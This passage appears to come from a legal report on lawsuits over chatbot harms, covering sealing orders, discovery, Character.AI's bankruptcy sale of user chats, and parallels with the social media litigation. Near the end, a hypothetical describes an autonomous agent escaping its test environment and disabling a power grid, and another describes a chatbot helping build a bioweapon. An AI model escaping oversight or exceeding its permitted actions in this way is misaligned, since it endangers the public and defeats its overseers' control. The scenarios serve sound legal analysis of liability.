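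In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court gave judges wide freedom to issue protective orders. A religious group had sued the newspaper for libel and had to give it information about members and donors. The court upheld an order that stopped the paper from publishing the information, reasoning that the paper had obtained it only through court procedures.

Once a lawyer files a document, the public gains a right of access, whose strength depends on what the document is for:

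| Where the material is | Federal courts in California | California's state courts |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged by the lawyers, never filed | A judge can restrict it for good cause | A judge can restrict it for good cause |
| Filed in a dispute about discovery | Good cause is usually enough to seal it | The strict sealing rule does not apply |
| Filed with a motion about the merits | The party must show compelling reasons | The judge must make five findings |

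The Ninth Circuit explained the federal test for sealing court records in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), where a safety group wanted to read sealed filings about an allegedly faulty power module in cars. The court required compelling reasons to seal any motion that is "more than tangentially related" to the merits. Embarrassment or the risk of more lawsuits is not enough by itself.

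California's rule on sealing court records comes from a 1999 case in which a judge had closed parts of a trial involving the actor Clint Eastwood. To seal a record, a judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs public access and supports sealing, and that leaving the record public would probably harm that interest. The sealing must also be narrow, with no less restrictive alternative. The parties' agreement isn't enough, so OpenAI and a family suing it can't seal a merits filing in San Francisco just because both want to.

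Florida's federal courts, where Garcia sued, give judges more discretion. After a college football player died in a crash blamed on a Firestone tyre, his parents settled and newspapers asked for the sealed documents. In *Chicago Tribune v. Bridgestone/Firestone* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit told the trial judge to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in health and safety. It also held that the public has no common-law right to see material filed only with discovery motions.

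A protective order can even keep evidence from the person who sued. Garcia testified that she was not allowed to see her son's last messages, although her lawyers had read them, because Character Technologies called them trade secrets. Companies often restrict their most sensitive material to lawyers so that competitors can't learn from it, but Garcia was not a competitor. If her testimony is accurate, the company's position is hard to defend. A boy's own messages reveal almost nothing about how a model works, and anyone with an account could see the kind of replies it wrote. The company would have had a better argument for withholding any hidden instructions or risk scores stored with the chats, and it could have removed those before showing her the rest.

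In *Raine*, the parents had their son's chats from the start, and OpenAI filed them under seal. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. Sealing the chats was convenient for the company, which could accuse the parents of quoting selectively while the public could not read the rest. But publishing a dead teenager's conversations without his family's consent would have drawn fair criticism. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision.

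The family's choice should weigh heavily, because the privacy at stake is mainly theirs and Adam's. OpenAI would need an overriding interest other than that privacy to keep his chats sealed. OpenAI also lost the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, even though she was dead and had no relative asking for openness.

### Discovery aimed at the families

In discovery, each side can demand evidence from the other, so a family that asks for a developer's emails must answer questions about its own life. According to *October 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025), OpenAI asked the Raines for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including "videos or photographs taken, or eulogies given". Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped file the Raines' original complaint.

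OpenAI has not defended this request in detail, but in December 2025 it said it was "only seeking information that’s relevant to the case". Some of the material could be relevant. The parents' wrongful-death claim covers the loss of their son's love and companionship, so their relationship with him is a legitimate subject. OpenAI also argues that other troubles in his life, rather than ChatGPT, explain his death, and friends who spoke at a service might know about them.

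OpenAI's request still looks too broad. The company could have asked for the names of people who knew Adam well and questioned a few of them. Photographs of mourners would add little. Whatever the company intended, other families now know that if they sue, the defendant's lawyers might seek details of a funeral, and some will decide not to sue or will settle before discovery.

During *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI also sent broad subpoenas to seven nonprofit groups that had signed open letters or petitions critical of the company, Batt and Dinçer write, citing NBC News. OpenAI wanted information about the groups' funders and their communications about its structure. It had a legitimate interest in learning whether Musk was paying for a campaign against it, but the groups said they had no connection to him. NBC also quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen,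 who called OpenAI's tactics "100% intended to intimidate". A narrower question about money from Musk would have served the stated purpose and burdened the groups much less.

### When the developer goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a judge supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

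The operating costs were probably decisive. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, about $7 million a month, according to figures from his declaration that 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without the lawsuits.

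A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops people from starting or continuing most suits against the company. The stay comes from a federal statute, unlike the pause a judge ordered in the San Francisco ChatGPT cases. Unless the bankruptcy judge lifts the stay, plaintiffs also can't use those suits to demand documents from the company. The stay usually doesn't protect other defendants, so a family could still sue Google or the founders. It also doesn't stop a government from enforcing its consumer-protection laws. Kentucky can continue its suit and seek an order against the company, though it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy.

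Injury claims rank low when a bankrupt company divides its money. Lenders with collateral come first, up to the value of the collateral, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. An injured person usually shares what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, ahead only of the shareholders. Liability insurance can improve a family's chances of being paid if the policy covers the claim.

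Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On 2 December it announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that a company called Smirks and Pangs will buy the app, brand and AI models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash before legal fees, so ordinary creditors may not recover everything they are owed.

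Even the families who settled may have been at risk of not being paid in full. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court did not finally dismiss *Garcia* until October 2026, the month of the bankruptcy. If Character Technologies still owed part of the settlement when it filed, the families would have had to claim that money as creditors. Google and the founders also signed the settlement, so they may have paid some or all of it.

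The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as it told creditors in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, an injured user would normally have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale, not from the buyer. Such an order can still affect lawsuits many years later. General Motors sold its main business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy, and Texas later sued the new company over drivers' privacy. A bankruptcy judge made Texas remove allegations about the old company's conduct, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*. States could still sue over the new company's own conduct.

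### Whose chats are for sale?

Users' conversations are part of Character.AI's value. The sale covers more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected, saying that the chats included discussions of self-harm with "therapist" characters and came with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. They also quoted the company's privacy policy, which told users that the company did not sell personal information for money.

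The company replied that its policy already allowed it to transfer the data with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Many privacy policies do allow this, and users who want to keep their accounts need their history to move with the app. But the states were mainly concerned about what the buyer could do with the data next. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), a standard contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October. The buyer had existed for one day when the company chose it as the opening bidder. Character Technologies later disclosed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it.

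The states seem to have won some protections. On 18 November the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That wording may not protect someone who wrote messages at 15 and is now 18, or a child who gave a false age. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

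He may find fewer active opponents by then. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, more than 30 states objected to its sale. Many settled their objections or stopped actively opposing the sale before or during the hearing, and five remained active opponents, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

Protecting these users' privacy could also destroy evidence. The states asked Judge Shannon to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. Jones points to federal settlements in which companies had to destroy models built with improperly collected data, including children's data. He also says nobody has established whether Sewell's chats remain in the company's datasets or helped train its models. If the company deletes everything, we may never find out. A child who has not yet sued would also lose the record of what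 the chatbot wrote, and experts could no longer test the model that wrote it.

Bankruptcy does not end a company's duty to keep evidence for suits that it faces or can reasonably expect. Character Technologies has that duty now, and Google and the founders have it for their own records if they expect further suits. After the sale, whether the evidence survives will depend largely on the contract and the judge's order. In its December announcement, the company explained what would happen to user accounts but not who would keep its internal emails and safety tests. A shell company with no staff would be a poor custodian. Judge Shannon could order a neutral party to hold a locked copy of the chats, models and internal records for litigation only, which would protect users without destroying the evidence.

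### Deleted logs and unwritten records

Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. ChatGPT users can delete a conversation, and OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. Deletion protects people who have confided in a chatbot, but it could also leave a family with no record of what happened. A company can generally delete data on a routine schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit. After that, if a federal judge finds that it deliberately destroyed electronic evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

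A copyright case shows how hard it is to set the limits. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in training. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris. OpenAI called the order an "overreach" that endangered users' privacy, a reasonable objection since most of those users had nothing to do with the newspaper. In the autumn a judge ended the general requirement. According to Batt and Dinçer, OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already saved, along with future output from accounts the newspaper identified.

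Those saved logs come from months when many people were using GPT-4o. A family whose relative deleted chats in that period might still be able to recover them, but it would have to ask the judge in its own case, and OpenAI has said it wants to avoid handing the logs over. In future cases, a court could order a company to keep logs only from accounts that its safety systems had flagged for self-harm or violence. This would preserve much of the useful evidence while affecting a small share of users.

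Attorney-client privilege can also keep internal messages from plaintiffs. It protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, so that people can be honest with their lawyers, and it covers a company's employees too. But it doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer on an ordinary business discussion doesn't make it privileged. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, if lawyers took part in OpenAI's debate about calling the police, the company may try to withhold some of the messages. The judge would then have to separate legal advice from a safety decision that managers would have had to make anyway.

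A company can avoid these disputes by not creating a record. Google, a defendant in several chatbot suits, let many employee chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours while it faced antitrust cases. In 2024 a federal judge wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". The antitrust cases were not about chatbots, but they suggest that a large AI developer might respond to the threat of discovery by writing less down.

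Liability gives companies a reason not to record or publish what they know about risks. A memo that identifies a danger and estimates the cost of fixing it can become the main exhibit in a claim for punitive damages. The economist Kip Viscusi tested this on mock jurors in 2000 and found that they gave companies little or no credit for analysing a risk before accepting it. Published test results can also be used against a company. The Raines' best evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened over long conversations comes from a report that OpenAI released voluntarily, which may discourage other companies from releasing similar reports.

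But writing nothing down is also risky, because a developer with no test results may look careless to a jury. Engineers also need written results to fix a model, and hundreds of researchers can't coordinate by phone alone. Developers will most likely keep running tests but write fewer frank opinions about what the results mean. That would hurt plaintiffs, because a manager's frank opinion is often the best evidence that the company understood a danger. Courts can't easily measure the loss, because they can't tell from the absence of a memo whether nobody noticed the danger or nobody wanted to write about it.

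### How records get opened

Anyone can ask a judge to unseal a court filing, even after the parties settle. The *Miami Herald* did this in a defamation suit against Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and an appeals court ordered the release of many filings in 2019, two years after the settlement. A journalist could make a similar request for any sealed filings in *Garcia*, starting with the September 2025 brief that cites Sewell's last messages. Garcia's own wish to read the messages would help the request. But a judge can unseal only what was filed with the court, and most discovery material never is.

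State attorneys general can demand documents during an investigation, before they sue, and a private settlement doesn't bind them. They also have less reason than a family to accept money in exchange for silence. In October 2026, an unredacted filing in Kentucky's suit made public further allegations that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting.

Plaintiffs' lawyers can also ask for a sharing clause in a protective order, which lets them pass confidential documents to lawyers with similar cases. The Ninth Circuit strongly favours this sharing because it avoids repeating the same discovery (*Foltz v. State Farm*, 2003). Such a clause could help families suing OpenAI in state and federal courts at the same time. It does little for the public because the lawyers who receive the documents must also keep them confidential.

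Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act goes further by making an agreement unenforceable if it conceals a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Judge Conway's ruling that Character.AI was a product for some purposes would help someone challenge a chatbot settlement under the act. But someone would have to bring that challenge, and it is less certain how much the act limits a federal court's own orders.

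A settlement can also require disclosure, as the Minnesota tobacco settlement did. Few individual families could insist on this, because the company would probably offer them less money. States and large groups of plaintiffs have more bargaining power. When the opioid maker Mallinckrodt went bankrupt, its deal with the states led to more than a million company documents being released in a public archive. The states in the Character.AI case have focused on privacy and children's safety, but they could also ask for documents to be released. Safety tests and managers' emails contain far less about individual users than the chats do, so the company could publish them with fairly light redactions.

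## How did the lawsuits against social media companies produce documents and verdicts?

The suits against social media companies over harm to young people began almost three years before the first chatbot suit, and some of the same lawyers have worked on both. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which later represented Megan Garcia, filed one of the earliest social media suits. Rachel Lanier, now a co-lead lawyer for the ChatGPT plaintiffs in San Francisco, helped win the first jury verdict for an injured social media user. Edelson, the firm that represents Adam Raine's parents, acted for five of the governments that settled with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in August 2026 (Edelson, 2026).

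The social media litigation is ongoing, but it has gone much further than any chatbot case. It has made internal research public and led to two verdicts and to settlements with nearly every state, worth at least $13 billion.

### Suing over features instead of posts

In January 2022 Tammy Rodriguez, a mother in Connecticut, sued Meta and Snap after her 11-year-old daughter's suicide, which she blamed on the girl's compulsive use of Instagram and Snapchat. Other families sued TikTok and YouTube as well. In October 2022 a panel of federal judges sent the federal cases to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, as MDL 3047. In multidistrict litigation (MDL), one judge handles discovery and pretrial rulings for similar federal cases from around the country. The cases in California state court went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles as JCCP 5255, the same kind of coordinated proceeding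 that OpenAI now faces.

To avoid Section 230, the plaintiffs sued over the design of the apps instead of users' posts. In a 300-page master complaint in Los Angeles, they alleged that the apps deliver "likes" and other rewards at unpredictable intervals, which forms habits more strongly than a fixed schedule does. They also complained of endless feeds, notifications at disruptive times and age checks that relied on children to give their real age.

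Kuhl ruled on the companies' demurrer in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) on 13 October 2023. She decided that the platforms were not products, which ended the strict liability claims, but she let the plaintiffs continue with negligence and with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed what it knew. She wrote that it was critical to her decision that the plaintiffs had blamed design features for their injuries, though she recognized that some of their allegations about eating disorders could be read as complaints about other users' posts.

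A month later, Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed product liability claims over features such as parental controls and age checks. She held that Section 230 barred product claims over others, including the algorithms that recommend posts and the lack of default limits on how long, or how late at night, a child could use an app.

The two judges disagreed about whether an app can be a product, but both sets of cases survived. This is encouraging for the families suing OpenAI. If the San Francisco judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families will be in roughly the same position as the Los Angeles plaintiffs in 2023, one of whom later won with a negligence claim.

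### How Meta's research became public

The most famous documents came from a leak. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal pages, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021, four months before Rodriguez sued. One internal slide said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, which makes it less alarming but still concerning.

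Lawyers learned from the leak what kind of research existed and therefore what to ask for. The leak is probably also why the plaintiffs in Los Angeles accused only Meta of concealment, although they sued all four companies for negligence.

The first substantial internal messages from the litigation itself appeared in March 2023, when the federal plaintiffs' complaint became public with fewer redactions. It quoted a Meta employee who wrote that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as many times as possible that day, but that the product teams were trying to get people to do exactly that. Internal research from other companies followed. Kuhl's ruling describes a 2018 study by Snap of "Streaks", a feature that rewards two friends for exchanging messages every day. Over a third of users said it was extremely or very important to keep a Streak going, and some called the stress "intolerable".

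In November 2023, a less redacted version of the Massachusetts attorney general's complaint also revealed an allegation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had overruled staff who wanted to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

The most damaging material took much longer to become public. In November 2025, most of a brief in which the federal plaintiffs opposed summary judgment was released. It described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. One employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

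That criticism of the method is partly valid. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. A week without Facebook is also little evidence of whether years of Instagram harmed a particular teenager. The study is better evidence of what Meta knew than of what its apps caused. But even on what Meta knew, readers saw only the extracts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen, because the documents behind the brief were still sealed.

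All of this became public before any jury had heard a case, mostly through complaints and motions. The judges' decisions on sealing therefore mattered at least as much to the public as the verdicts did.

### The trials of 2026

The first injury trial began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., testified that her addiction to social media began in childhood and worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled just before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants (Claims Journal, 2026). Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

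On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and their negligence a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

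The K.G.M. appeal could directly affect the chatbot cases because a published appellate decision, unlike Kuhl's rulings, would bind the San Francisco judge. If the appeal continues, California could have a binding rule for distinguishing design from content before any ChatGPT case reaches a jury.

New Mexico won a larger sum in the same month. The state had sued Meta in state court in December 2023, accusing the company of harming children's mental health and hiding what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jurors found thousands of violations and set a $375 million penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and restricted Meta's AI chatbots. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

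After March, the companies avoided further verdicts by settling the two private cases that came closest to trial. A small Kentucky school district was due to go to trial first among some 1,200 districts seeking compensation for the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. Meta settled with it on 21 May, three weeks before the trial date, and the other three companies also settled. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

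### What Meta agreed with the states

Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over features that they said encouraged compulsive use by children. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in federal court in Oakland, on 18 August 2026. The summary of Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* calls it a "potential trillion-dollar" case. In the first week jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from current and former staff who had studied how teenagers used the company's time-limit tools. Zuckerberg was expected to testify later.

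Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It requires Meta to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports a separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion. The $18 billion total in many reports combines the Texas deal with the maximum payment under the main agreement.

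The settlement with Meta requires unusually specific changes to its apps. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing them the number of likes, offer them a feed without personalised recommendations, and ban the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg had allegedly protected. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can report concerns to the attorneys general.

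Gonzalez Rogers had said that private plaintiffs could not use a product claim to demand safeguards like the time limits and the night block. A settlement can still include such safeguards, because a company facing enough risk will agree to measures that a court might never have ordered.

Some terms also become stricter if competitors join, with the daily limit falling to one hour and the night block running from 10pm to 7am. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. Meta has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, but the argument is sound and also applies to chatbots. If OpenAI alone agreed to end certain conversations, some users would go to a less careful developer.

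Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal for the 29 states in the federal case the same day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she also raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. had ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had allegedly advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. OpenAI's privilege claims could face the same objection if lawyers are found to have shaped its safety research or its decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

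California's summary of the settlement mentions no duty to publish internal documents, so in this respect the states got less than Minnesota did from the tobacco companies. The deal also ended the trial before Zuckerberg and most of the other witnesses could testify. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can still try to make more documents public.

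### The same intervals applied to chatbots

If the chatbot suits take as long to reach each stage as the social media suits did, counting from the first suit in each group, the dates would be these:

| Stage | Social media suits | Months after first suit | Counting from *Garcia* (October 2024) | Counting from *Raine* (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages public through a suit | March 2023 | 14 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
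| First major ruling on design claims | October 2023 | 21 | July 2026 | May 2027 |
| First verdict | March 2026 | 50 | December 2028 | October 2029 |
| First broad settlement | August 2026 | 55 | May 2029 | March 2030 |

*Raine* is the better starting point for predicting what will happen with OpenAI, because *Garcia* was against a different company and has settled. But the social media suits are only one group of cases, which is little to base a forecast on, and the chatbot suits have already moved faster in one respect and slower in another. Judge Conway ruled on Garcia's design claims after seven months, compared with 21 in the social media suits. Documents have taken longer to come out. By early December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, the injury suits had made almost none of OpenAI's internal messages public, probably in part because the cases were paused when they were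 coordinated in San Francisco.

A state could reach a verdict sooner than the families. New Mexico's suit took about 27 months from filing to verdict, in the state's own court and against a single company. At that pace, Florida's suit against OpenAI would reach a verdict in September 2028, and the eight suits filed in October 2026 would reach verdicts in early 2029. A first chatbot verdict in 2028 or 2029 seems a reasonable guess, provided that at least one case doesn't settle.

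### Why Meta settled, and whether OpenAI would

The number of plaintiffs mattered a great deal. Meta could easily afford its part of a $6 million verdict, but 2,000 such verdicts would total $12 billion. On the same assumption, the roughly 90 chatbot suits would total $540 million. Both figures are crude, because many plaintiffs would lose and a jury might award far more for a death than for depression. Still, a developer with a few dozen suits in one proceeding can afford to settle each strong case as it approaches trial, while the social media companies can't do that indefinitely with thousands.

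State investigations mattered even more, because the broad settlement was with the states. A state can seek a separate penalty for every violation, so the penalties it can seek grow with the number of users rather than the number of people who hire a lawyer. OpenAI faces growing pressure of the same kind. Ten states have sued it, fewer than the 29 in the federal case against Meta, but they began sooner. The first sued ten months after *Raine*, while the states' joint suit against Meta came 21 months after Rodriguez sued. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement encouraged the attorneys general, and point out that the new claims closely follow the old ones. The states now claim that chatbots manipulate users and make them dependent through flattery and imitation of human emotion, much as they claimed social media did through likes and endless feeds.

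The chatbot plaintiffs have nothing like the Haugen documents. Former employees have criticised OpenAI's safety testing, and people at the company told reporters about the argument over the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But nobody has leaked an unpublished OpenAI study of ChatGPT's effect on its users' mental health. Such a study may not exist, and if it does, the plaintiffs will probably have to get it through discovery.

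They have had more success with judges. Judge Corley's order to release the shooter's conversations suggests that at least one federal judge won't keep sensitive material secret just because OpenAI asks. The San Francisco court applies the same strict state rule on sealing as the Los Angeles court.

Chatbots differ from social media in two ways that change what plaintiffs need from those judges. A teenager on Instagram sees thousands of posts by other people, and it is hard to tell which of them did harm, which is partly why the social media plaintiffs relied on the companies' research. A chatbot writes its own replies, which weakens the Section 230 defence, and the transcript usually preserves them in order. Adam Raine's parents could therefore describe what ChatGPT told their son before they had seen any documents from OpenAI. The transcript also helps the defence, because it includes ChatGPT's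 suggestions that he seek help.

K.G.M. could tell the jury herself what had happened to her, but in most of the best-known chatbot cases the person harmed cannot testify. A case brought by a surviving plaintiff, such as Allan Brooks or Mariah Hill, might therefore make a better first trial.

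## Which legal rules from these cases would apply to an AI catastrophe?

If the families suing OpenAI win, appellate courts may settle rules that victims of a much larger disaster could use. How useful those rules would be depends on the disaster, so it helps to imagine two.

In the attack, a man subscribes to a chatbot and claims to be a graduate student. Over two months, it helps him solve technical problems that had kept him from making a biological weapon. The developer's safety system flags his account twice, but a reviewer clears him. He releases the weapon, and 20,000 people die.

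In the blackout scenario, a developer uses an autonomous agent on its own computers to speed up research and has never sold it. The agent gets out of its test environment and, while pursuing its task, disables the control systems of a regional power grid. The power stays off for nine days in January. Three thousand people die, pipes burst in thousands of buildings, and many undamaged businesses lose a week's sales.

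A win for the plaintiffs in the chatbot cases would affect each part of a later claim roughly as follows:

| What the victims must establish | The attack | The blackout |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system is a product | Helps, mostly with claims about safeguards | No difference, because nobody bought the agent |
| The developer owed them a duty | Helps a lot if bystanders win, very little if only users' families do | Little difference, because a general duty already exists |
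| The harm was foreseeable | Helps if a court rules on flagged accounts | Little difference |
| A safer design was feasible | Helps with refusals, but could hurt if a reviewer made the mistake | No difference if product law doesn't apply |
| The developer's fault caused the harm | Helps a little | Helps if courts relax the proof they require |
| A criminal's act doesn't excuse the developer | Helps a lot if bystanders win | No difference, because there is no criminal |
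| The First Amendment is no defence | Helps a lot | Little difference |
| Executives and suppliers are liable too | Helps if a jury blames an executive personally | Helps with executives, less with suppliers |
| The law compensates the loss | Little difference | Little difference |

### Products and designs

If California's appellate courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, the attack's victims could also use strict liability, because the developer sold the attacker access to the model. The ruling wouldn't help the blackout's victims. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a product. It doesn't cover an agent that a developer uses internally, a model stolen from the developer's servers, or a model lent to a trusted tester. Negligence covers all three, but the gap in product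 liability is serious because many researchers expect some of the worst risks to come from models that companies use internally.

Even for the attack's victims, a product ruling might help less than it seems to, particularly under the consumer-expectation test. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the product claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. California has let bystanders sue under strict liability since 1969, but a test based on users' expectations works badly when the user wants to hurt the bystanders. If the Raines won because ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary users expect, their win would do little to help the attack's victims.

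The risk-benefit test suits the victims better. They could argue that a safer model would have refused to help, and the developer would reply that such a model would also obstruct legitimate biological research. An appellate ruling that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm would help the victims, because it would treat refusal as a feasible alternative design.

But in the attack, a reviewer also wrongly cleared the account, and no change to the model would have corrected that mistake. Ramakrishnan worries that jury instructions about design could distract jurors from how a company tests a model, monitors it and decides who may use it. Courts sometimes also bar jurors who find no design defect from finding the company negligent. A win for the plaintiffs in a chatbot case could therefore hurt later victims if it led courts to treat every safety failure as a design question.

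A claim in the Florida State University litigation avoids this problem. One victim's family accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Plaintiffs typically bring this claim against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver, and it doesn't require a defect in the car. If a court applied negligent entrustment to chatbots, the attack's victims could argue that the developer should have stopped serving a man its own system had flagged twice.

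### Duty and other people's crimes

Existing law already establishes most of the duty of care that the blackout's victims would need for a claim. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in Lawfare, a company must take reasonable care towards everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, including people who are not its customers.

Courts sometimes narrow this duty because a disaster has so many victims. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building. Jurors in another case had found the electricity company grossly negligent. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed the tenant no duty over the stairs, because his landlord bought the electricity for them and the court wanted to limit the company's liability. An AI developer sued over a blackout would certainly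 cite this decision. Plaintiffs would find no good answer to it in the chatbot cases, because even the largest concerns a single school.

In the attack, a criminal comes between the developer and the victims, so cases about violence against bystanders matter much more than suicide cases. A court can decide what OpenAI owed Adam Raine without considering what it owes strangers. Suicide cases also involve issues that wouldn't arise after an attack, such as the terms the user accepted, the user's share of the fault, and whether suicide breaks the chain of causation. Like the attack's victims, the people shot in Tumbler Ridge had no say in how the person who harmed them used AI. In both the shooting and the attack, the developer's system had flagged the user.

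The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs mainly complain that OpenAI didn't tell the police what it knew. In the hypothetical attack, the model also gives the man an ability he lacked. The claim that ChatGPT helped the Florida State gunman plan his shooting is closer to this, although he would have known without a chatbot that guns kill.

If Jane Doe wins because OpenAI could have warned one identifiable woman, the attack's victims would gain little, since their killer threatened nobody in particular. A ruling that OpenAI should have reported a threat to an unnamed group of people would help them far more.

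As in the shooting cases, the attacker's crime would not necessarily excuse the developer. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man killed by anthrax alleged that it came from a poorly secured government laboratory. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to protect the public from its theft and misuse. A developer that lets someone steal a dangerous model looks much like that laboratory. But a developer that sells subscriptions also looks like a shop, and courts have been reluctant to hold shops responsible for what customers do with ordinary goods. The bystander cases could show which comparison judges prefer.

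Foreseeability should be easier to prove after a catastrophe than after a suicide. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which under the statute includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A company that has written such a plan would struggle to argue that the blackout was unforeseeable. In the case of the attack, the company could still argue that it had no reason to suspect this particular man, so a ruling on what OpenAI should have concluded from a flagged account would be useful.

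### Causation

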